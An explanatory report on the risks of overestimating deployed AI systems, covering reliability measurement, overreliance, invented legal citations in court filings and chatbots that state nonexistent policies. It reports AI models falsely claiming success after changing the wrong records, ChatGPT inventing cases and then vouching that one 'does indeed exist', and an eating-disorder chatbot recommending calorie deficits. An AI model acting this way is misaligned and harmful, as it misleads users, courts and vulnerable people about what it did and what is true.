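# Safety risks when organisations overestimate what deployed AI systems can reliably do

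## What does it mean to overestimate a deployed AI system?

An organisation overestimates a deployed AI system when it relies on a level of performance that the system does not deliver in use. The system may be a chatbot that answers customers, a tool that drafts legal documents, a feature that steers a car or a program that selects patients for treatment. Harm follows when people act on a wrong output or when the output takes effect automatically. The subject draws on reliability engineering, which studies how machines fail, and human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Improvements in AI systems have not eliminated the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025 and that commercial deployment had greatly increased as a result.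 It also found that no combination of methods yet ensures the high reliability that critical domains require.

In an invented case, an online marketplace wants to stop paying staff to answer refund requests. A software company demonstrates an AI system, which answers all 20 sample requests correctly. The marketplace connects the system to its payment records and lets it approve or refuse refunds without review.

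The software company is the provider because it develops the AI product and makes claims about it. The marketplace is the integrator because it builds the system into its own service. A customer who types in a request is an end user. The merchant who sold the goods is an affected third party because it pays for any refund but never dealt with the system.

None of these parties knows how often the system gets this marketplace's requests wrong, though that figure matters to all of them. The provider has test scores, but they come from tasks it chose and don't cover this marketplace's refund rules. The marketplace knows its rules and customers, but it has seen the system answer only 20 questions, all picked by someone else. The customer sees one fluent reply, and the merchant sees a debit.

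Twenty correct answers are weak evidence of how often a system is right. If errors occur at random and the samples resemble real requests, a system that answers 95% of requests correctly will get 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and a 90% system will do so about 12% of the time. At 1,000 requests a day, the 95% system gets about 50 wrong daily.

### Capability, reliability and assumed competence

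The demonstration showed capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report capability as an average test score. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs under the conditions of use, and how limited the harm is when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into parts drawn from aviation, nuclear power and car-making. They ask whether a system gives the same result on a second run, whether it still works when a request is reworded or a database call fails, whether its stated confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong, and how severe its failures are.

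An AI system's average score doesn't show how consistently it can complete the same task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran AI models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but got all 20 right on only 47.5% of the tasks.

Assumed competence is the level of performance a workflow depends on, whether or not anyone has measured it. Organisations seldom write it down, but it can often be inferred from how they set up the work. Suppose the marketplace has a single clerk for complaints, who can correct five bad refunds a day. The workflow then assumes at most five errors in 1,000 requests. At 95% accuracy there are 50, and the danger comes from the 45 that nobody has planned for. If the marketplace had known the true error rate, it could have hired more clerks,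 capped refund amounts or kept the difficult requests for staff, and the same system might have done little harm.

A less accurate system can be safer than a more accurate one if its failures are predictable. Suppose a system handles only 80% of 1,000 requests correctly, but all its failures are on orders paid by gift card. Staff take over those orders, and no wrong answer reaches a customer. If another system is right 95% of the time but its errors follow no pattern anyone can find, 50 wrong answers go out unless staff re-read all 1,000 requests. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that a less capable system whose failures are tied to identifiable features of the task is substantially easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. But the integrator has to know the pattern. AI systems tend to be strong and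 weak in places people do not expect, so guessing from experience with human staff is a poor substitute for checking where the system fails.

Vehicle engineers call the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes this definition from the vehicle standard SAE J3016 and lists example conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. Guidance from the University of York also requires the vehicle to detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then to hand control to a driver or bring itself to a safe state. The refund system's domain might similarly be card payments under £100, made within the past 30 days, with a written complaint in English. Writing these limits in a manual protects people only if the workflow also detects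 requests outside them, such as one for £4,000, and sends them to a person.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence. The refund demonstration provides a little evidence but no definition of failure or statement of operating conditions. Nobody has decided whether failure includes refusing a valid refund or only paying an invalid one. The 20 answers are also evidence only about the exact set-up that produced them, and that set-up changes if the provider swaps in a new model or the marketplace rewrites its returns policy.

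### Three mistaken beliefs

An integrator can overestimate a system by believing that it does a task it cannot do at all. The marketplace might expect its system to tell honest complaints of damage from dishonest ones, but the system has only the customer's text, so it cannot do this when the text doesn't contain enough information. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into categories, one of which is impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's face. The paper argues that critics of AI, as well as its sellers, tend to assume that a deployed product works. This belief can persist despite direct evidence against it. New York's transit authority, for example, went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. The paper's cases come from a collection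 of incidents and controversies that journalists helped to assemble, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

A subtler mistake is to believe that the system will always do what it usually does. This belief is hard to dislodge because experience keeps confirming it. A failure can also look like a success. Li and colleagues describe runs in which a model changed the wrong record, or changed the right record incorrectly, and still reported success. A customer who reads "your refund is on its way" cannot tell that the refund has failed until the money doesn't arrive, and a merchant wrongly debited may not check for weeks.

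An organisation may also overestimate a system because it believes a person will catch the failures. Suppose the marketplace has a clerk approve each refund before it takes effect. If the clerk handles 1,000 approvals in an eight-hour day, each one gets about 29 seconds, and the clerk may be reading the system's summary of the order instead of the order itself. Pan and colleagues give an example from maintenance work. A retrieval tool fetches a procedure that has been replaced by a newer one, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed.

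Each of these mistaken beliefs needs a different remedy. If the task is impossible for the system, training reviewers better will not help, and the integrator has to drop the task or supply the missing information. If performance is uneven, the organisation needs to measure it repeatedly and narrow the system's use. If the human check is doubtful, the organisation needs to test it, for instance by slipping known errors into the reviewer's queue and counting how many are caught. The beliefs also reinforce one another. For example, a firm that knows its system makes errors may deploy it anyway because it relies on a reviewer who in practice checks very little.

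### How outputs go wrong and why people accept them

Hallucination is false content that a generative model (one that produces text or images) presents as fact. The refund system might cite a 60-day returns window that is not in the marketplace's policy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, like an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer.

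A common countermeasure is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question. Here the software would look up the returns policy and pass the relevant page to the model with the customer's request. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such techniques make failures less likely but usually do not eliminate them. For example, the search may fetch an outdated policy, or the model may misread the current one.

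Overreliance is depending on a system more than its performance warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour rather than a feeling, so a clerk who distrusts the refund system but approves its decisions because the queue is long still overrelies on it. They found that cases of overreliance in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, had increased as AI use spread and had made up a sustained share of all incidents. This evidence is limited because the reports do not record how many times people used the systems without trouble, so they give no rate of failure.

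Automation complacency is the decline in monitoring that sets in when a system usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring the tendency, notes that it affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. For the marketplace, this means that if the provider improves the system from one error in 20 to one in 2,000, far fewer errors will reach the clerk, but the clerk will be more likely to miss the ones that do.

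### When a mistaken belief becomes a safety risk

Plenty of overestimates do no damage worth mentioning. What matters is how severe each failure is, how many times the system runs, whether anyone can undo the result, and whether a human check stands before the effect. A rough formula connects them:

expected harm = N × f × (1 − d) × s

Here N is the number of uses, f the failure rate, d the share of failures that the human check catches, and s the average harm from a failure that gets through. Reversibility affects s, since a mistake that staff can quickly undo does less harm. With 1,000 requests a day, a 5% failure rate, no check and an average loss of £40, the refund system causes losses of £2,000 a day. A clerk who catches 80% of the errors reduces that to £400. If the marketplace assumes 80% but the clerk catches only 20%, the loss is £1,600, four times what the marketplace expects.

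Averages mislead when a rare failure is far worse than the rest. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average could hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They also say that the reliability a system needs depends on how independently it works. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors because a programmer reviews the code, whereas a customer-service chatbot's answer is often the final action. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

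The harm takes several forms. Physical harm is injury or damage from a machine's movement, as when a car fails to brake. Health harm comes from a wrong diagnosis, wrong treatment or denial of care. Financial harm is lost money or income. Legal harm can fall on a person, who loses liberty or a right, or on the organisation, which incurs a penalty. Providers acknowledge many of these harms. In a notice quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), Microsoft warns that overreliance on its office assistant Copilot could lead to financial loss, psychological harm and physical harm, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output.

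Michigan's MIDAS algorithm wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. Raji and colleagues describe one man it flagged, Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy; the state cleared him two years later. They also mention Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. Neither man had chosen to use the system whose error harmed him. Officials could withdraw the accusations, but they could not give Russell back the two years or undo Williams's arrest.

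### Needless distrust

The opposite error is to rely on a system less than its performance warrants. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse", and they attribute disuse largely to false alarms. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the equipment's potential benefits. Unrealistic expectations can also lead to disuse. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and judge it harshly after it makes a mistake. An inflated claim about a system may therefore lead people to rely on it too much at first and too little later.

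If the marketplace's managers respond to a bad week by ordering staff to redo every request from scratch, the firm pays for both the system and the staff, and customers wait longer. The staff also make mistakes of their own, some of which the system would have avoided. In medicine, ignoring a correct warning can mean missing an illness.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the goal as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By that standard, a clerk who approves everything from a very accurate system is only complying, even if the results are good. Refusing help is sometimes right. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an aid than without it once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. Managers can reasonably switch off a refund system that unreliable, but they need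 to measure its error rate to know whether it is that bad.

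## How do invented citations get into court filings?

Overreliance on AI is unusually easy to see in court filings, because they are public and opponents have good reason to look for mistakes. In US courts, lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A citation such as "925 F.3d 1339" gives the volume, the series of law reports and the page. By including it, the lawyer tells the judge that the decision exists and supports the point. A language model can write a citation in the same form for a decision that does not exist.

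The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), written by the federal judge in New York who heard the case, describes it in enough detail to show what went unchecked at each stage.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, all of it in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT for the first time, assuming it was "like a super search engine".

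Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, rather than asking whether it does. The answer cited no cases, so he asked for case law in support, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. The New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage* observes that invented authorities often favour the person who wrote the query. A neutral question, or a request for cases on the other side, might have shown Schwartz how weak his position was, but only a search of real court records could have shown him that the cases did not exist.

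Schwartz knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation, and he searched for one of the cases ChatGPT had given him, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. He couldn't find it. His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before he first cited the case or before he later sent the court a supposed copy. He assumed that the decision might be unpublished or difficult to access, but the search had failed because ChatGPT had invented the case. The workflow needed a rule that lawyers leave a case out of the brief if nobody can find it.

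Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the document on 1 March 2023, because Schwartz could not practise in that federal court. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, read the text for flow and grammar but opened none of the cases. Neither lawyer had seen the full text of any of the invented decisions, though anyone outside the firm would have assumed that both vouched for the citations.

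Avianca's lawyers noticed within two weeks and said in their 15 March reply that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz read it but did not withdraw the filing. In April the judge ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce the decisions. Schwartz gathered excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed an affidavit attaching them. Reading the Varghese opinion would have been enough to show that something was wrong, because it starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a different man, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

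Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real. ChatGPT answered that the case "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. Schwartz's first affidavit suggested that he had asked before giving the cases to the court. His later declaration said that he asked in May, after the court had received the fake cases and Judge Castel had threatened sanctions. Castel treated the changing story as a sign of bad faith. Whenever he asked, ChatGPT's answer could not verify the case, because it came from the same text-generating process that had produced the case.

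Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply. He therefore penalised them at least as much for ten weeks of evasion as for the first mistake.

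### What the case count measures

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began listing similar cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives his total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the judge must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

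Charlotin's list can include cases in which the court punished no one. Many of its decisions from January 2026 ended in a warning. In one, a Florida court found that a plaintiff's attempts to correct the errors weighed against sanctions.

Most US entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill, which sells legal data, analysed the list on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the US. Of the US decisions, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 already recorded for 2026. Only 116 of the 587 carried a professional sanction. Where a lawyer's entry recorded a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

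Charlotin's list doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many fake citations go unnoticed. A fake citation is listed only if someone uses AI, the AI invents it, the filer misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. A change at any of these stages changes the count. The total is small beside the 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts in 2025, a figure Liu, Stammbach and Henderson give in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* The US accounts for so many of the entries partly because its court records are easier to search.

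The count may now be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he does not consider hallucinated citations a major problem overall. His explanation is plausible, but the latest figures are likely to rise as he finds more decisions. The drop could also mean that subtler errors, which judges are less likely to notice, are replacing invented cases.

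Direct tests of models are easier to interpret. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so these results do not contradict Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in 2026.

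A low error rate per citation can still mean a high error rate per filing. If a document has ten citations and errors occur independently, a hallucination rate of 1.23% per citation would put at least one hallucinated citation in about 12% of documents (1 − 0.9877^10). At 6.57%, about 49% would have one. Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. In LeTennier, a New York case that NYSBA discusses, a lawyer pleaded that 90% of the citations were accurate, but this did not persuade the court. At that rate, again assuming independent errors, only about 35% of ten-citation filings would be free of errors.

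### Which lawyers are involved

Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford looked up the lawyers behind 114 of Charlotin's US cases, dated from June 2023 to October 2025. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* reports that half of the 129 firms and offices involved were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The filings came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. Court records named the AI tool in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

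These figures are not enough to conclude that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would supply many of the cases even if every firm made errors at the same rate. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, because they have more staff and better databases. Still, two of the firms involved, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, have more than 1,000 lawyers each.

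The figures on tools need similar caution. ChatGPT may appear most often because more people use it, and a lawyer who used several tools may not know which one produced the error. In Vaquill's later analysis, 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries named a tool. About 57 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold specifically to lawyers.

### Tools made for lawyers

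Companies that sell legal AI tools try to prevent invented cases with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model draws on a database of real law. Some companies advertised the results as "hallucination-free". beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) summarises a review by Charlotin, who found that most of the main vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

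In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They wrote more than 200 questions, including ordinary research queries, questions whose answers depended on the state or the date, and questions based on a false premise. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also reports this result.

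Those rates are not comparable with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, because Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that a model misrepresents. The rates are also out of date, since Magesh and colleagues tested versions from 2024, alongside GPT-4. A firm cannot use their results to judge how a current product performs.

*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a newer test in which Harvey, a legal AI company, examined briefs written by AI models. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

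In legal research, retrieval may return a decision that uses the right vocabulary but settles a different question. A search on abortion limits could also return Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Even when retrieval finds the right decision, the model may present the losing side's argument as the court's view. All these citations lead to real cases, so a quick lookup will falsely reassure the reader.

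Recent rulings show that lawyers still need to check the output of specialised tools. In United States v. Farris, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the federal appeals court warned that a reputable supplier does not remove the risk of errors. In Fletcher v. Experian, decided two months earlier, a lawyer named the legal research products Casetext and vLex among her sources. The court did not determine which source produced the errors, so the case is weaker evidence about the tools.

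A lawyer may not know what a tool does. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited nonexistent authorities across eight filings. The lawyer who had used the AI platform wrongly believed that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked its own citations. Schwartz had made much the same mistake about ChatGPT, but her tool was designed for legal work, which made the belief easier to hold.

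Training and seniority do not guarantee a proper check either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the AI subcommittee at a firm with its own AI policy and more than 200 trained staff. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and did not sanction the firm. Judges can make these errors too. Charlotin's list includes a January 2026 decision from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, that names a judge as the AI user and records four fabricated cases.

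As in Mata, lawyers often made matters worse after someone found the error. The lawyer in Fletcher had to pay $2,500, and the court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In Lnu v. Blanche, which another federal appeals court decided in June 2026, the lawyers filed a motion to correct their mistakes without disclosing that they had used AI. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. These penalties are therefore a poor guide to how serious the original errors were.

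Invented references also appear outside courts. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government that cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic noticed the errors after the government had published the report. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and refunded part of its fee. Similar mistakes may be harder to detect in consulting than in litigation, because no opposing lawyer has the job of looking up a report's sources. Charlotin's list would include them only if they reached a court.

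### Automated citation checkers

Some citation errors are much easier to catch than others. A database lookup can show whether a case exists, and commercial services called citators can show whether a court has overturned it. But someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit where Hicks works, offers a free tool that can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's database and flag those it cannot find, though a match shows only that the case exists.

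AI systems can attempt the harder checks. Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,300 excerpts of legal writing, most of them from real briefs into which the researchers had inserted errors. The models could search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 did best, catching 84.4% of the errors. It reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, and caught 83.2% of misrepresented decisions but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. It also found citation mistakes in the original briefs, which lawyers had written before 2022.

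The drawback was that GPT-5 raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 55%. Together with the 84.4% catch rate, that implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct. More than half of the citations a lawyer had to recheck would therefore be fine. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in practice, because about a quarter of the test citations contained errors and a typical filing should contain far fewer.

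In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models can tell when a real case does not support a claim. He changed either the case or only the page number in genuine citations, then gave the models the text of the cited page. The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. They often accepted a page because it discussed the right topic. Some of these misses may be debatable, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

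Stricter checking brought more false alarms here as well. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1% of valid citations in court opinions, but it caught just 36.5% of citations to the wrong page. GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning struck a more useful balance, catching about 60% and wrongly flagging about 13%. In a document with 40 citations, two of them to the wrong page, GPT-5.4 would on average find about one of the two errors and raise about five false alarms. If the lawyer then treated every unflagged citation as verified, the other error would reach the court.

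Better models will not remove every limit on checking citations. Liu and colleagues note that many US opinions are behind paywalls and that free databases often lack official page numbers, so a checker cannot always access the page it needs to verify. People representing themselves have the same difficulty. Canada provides free access to most court opinions through a database called CanLII, which makes it more reasonable to expect an unrepresented person to check that a case exists.

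### Carelessness or a bad workflow?

Invented citations may get into filings because some lawyers are careless, or because AI makes drafting so quick that proper checking becomes the part of the job that takes the most time and money. The remedy depends on the explanation, since punishment and training should reduce carelessness but do not give a lawyer more hours or access to a better database.

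There is good evidence of carelessness. LoDuca signed without opening any of the cases, and Schwartz did not disclose a failed search. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who were each involved in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days. At one minute per citation, a lawyer could look up 30 citations in half an hour, so neither time nor expense can explain why a lawyer with access to a free database would file invented cases.

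Many of these lawyers skipped the quick step of looking up the citations because they did not think they needed it. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", and the State Farm lawyer thought that the software had already checked. Calling such lawyers careless leaves out that they trusted a safeguard that did not exist. Correcting that belief requires accurate information about the tool, but a firm can also make the lookup compulsory whatever its lawyers believe.

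The time that checking takes is a better explanation for errors involving real cases. If reading the relevant part of each decision takes 15 minutes, checking 30 citations takes seven and a half hours, while a model can produce the draft in minutes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes the general point that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves. Liu and colleagues cite lawyers who told courts that they had lacked the time to check. The researchers also found that newer models put more citations in each document and draw on less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. Opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges then have to do the checking.

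The evidence is not enough to determine how many errors each explanation accounts for, because the list includes only people whom courts caught and contains little about how they worked. Courts have nevertheless begun to order specific checks. In January 2026 a federal court in Georgia required a lawyer to swear, with every document filed there, that he or she had personally checked all citations and quotations. The same month, a federal court in Montana ordered a self-represented litigant to file hard copies of every authority cited. An order like Montana's forces the filer to look for each case, but the court still has to examine the copies, because the lawyers in Mata responded to a similar order with excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

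## What happens when a chatbot promises a policy that does not exist?

Opposing lawyers find fake citations because they have a reason to look them up, but nobody has the job of checking what a chatbot tells a customer. People usually ask about a refund or a fee because they don't know the rule, so they can't tell whether the answer is true, and the company may never look at the exchange unless someone complains.

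### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot told Moffatt that the airline offered reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, and that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out requests made after travel.

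Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused it. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply had linked to the correct page. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed $880 (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars).

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

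Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The airline owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot's statement, and its representative had conceded that the chatbot's wording was misleading.

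Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. For the same reason, he found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, which established the loss. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

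The decision does not settle how much testing would count as reasonable care, because Air Canada offered almost no evidence. The airline did not file the contract terms it relied on or explain what kind of system the chatbot was. The exchange took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the chatbot may have displayed an outdated sentence that a person had written. The case is therefore poor evidence that a language model invented the answer, though it does show that a company can be liable for its chatbot's wrong answer.

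### How the false answer arises

In April 2025, users of Cursor's AI-assisted code editor found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. Some wrote to customer support and received a reply from "Sam" that described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, co-founder Michael Truell apologised and blamed the logouts on a bug. Fortune reports that a wave of cancellations followed.

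A language model builds a reply from words that are likely to follow the question. Companies often restrict logins for security reasons, so a security rule was a plausible explanation for the logouts. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* calls this confabulation, in which a system fills a gap in its information with something that sounds right. Retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a company's documents for relevant information, would not have helped if nobody at Cursor had yet written a note about the bug.

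A chatbot can also give a false answer when its source documents are correct. In April 2025, the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic clinic, was asked whether the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. In response to two further questions, it gave two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the clinic and has published the judgment. The clinic told the court that its contractor had supplied the chatbot only with the clinic's own web pages and lists of common questions. Both sides agreed that those texts made no false claims about the directors. The site had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors who worked there, and the model may have attached those titles to the directors, but the court did not determine the cause.

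Air Canada's website had two versions of one policy, so its chatbot may have drawn on the wrong one rather than invented a policy. A chatbot can similarly use the wrong number. In June 2026 a BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew a chatbot's offer to buy a customer's car for C$27,162.79. The Drive's *BMW dealer forced to pay $5,000 extra for used X3* cites the dealer's sales manager, who said that after a miscommunication by an employee the chatbot had mistaken the customer's debt for the dealer's price. The dealer reinstated the offer after CBC News called.

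In each case, no employee reviewed the chatbot's answer before the customer received it. Each company relied on its chatbot to state the company's terms correctly, and a customer, reporter or consumer group was the first to test whether it did.

### Wrong advice about law and health

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The city advertised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. Reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in March 2024. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot said employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, though the third is allowed in rare circumstances. If an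 employer followed this advice, a waiter could lose tips and might never have heard of the chatbot.

City officials had known about the danger. At a panel that month, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, mentioned the Air Canada dispute, said "That can't happen to government", and added that the chatbot had already "garnered trust". After the reporters published their findings, the city added a more prominent warning against using the answers as professional advice, though the chatbot told the reporters, when asked, that they could use it for professional business advice.

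A city spokesperson said in Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024) that the service had given thousands of people timely, accurate answers. That may be true, but neither the city's figure nor the reporters' tests give an error rate. The reporters' findings were serious because the chatbot failed on ordinary questions for a business owner, including what the minimum wage is.

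The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and proposed scrapping it to save about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". A mayoral spokesperson said a member of the transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the cut. The shutdown therefore resulted from press coverage and a budget gap rather than the city's own monitoring. The city still uses AI elsewhere. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) mentions a tool that matches residents' photographs to the right type of service request.

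The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) relied on a chatbot for people at much greater risk. In May 2023 it closed a helpline that, according to KFF Health News, nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, and said that a chatbot called Tessa would replace it. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tested Tessa. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that it recommended losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 calories a day fewer than she burned. A focus on weight loss can make an eating disorder worse. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. The article does not identify a patient who was harmed.

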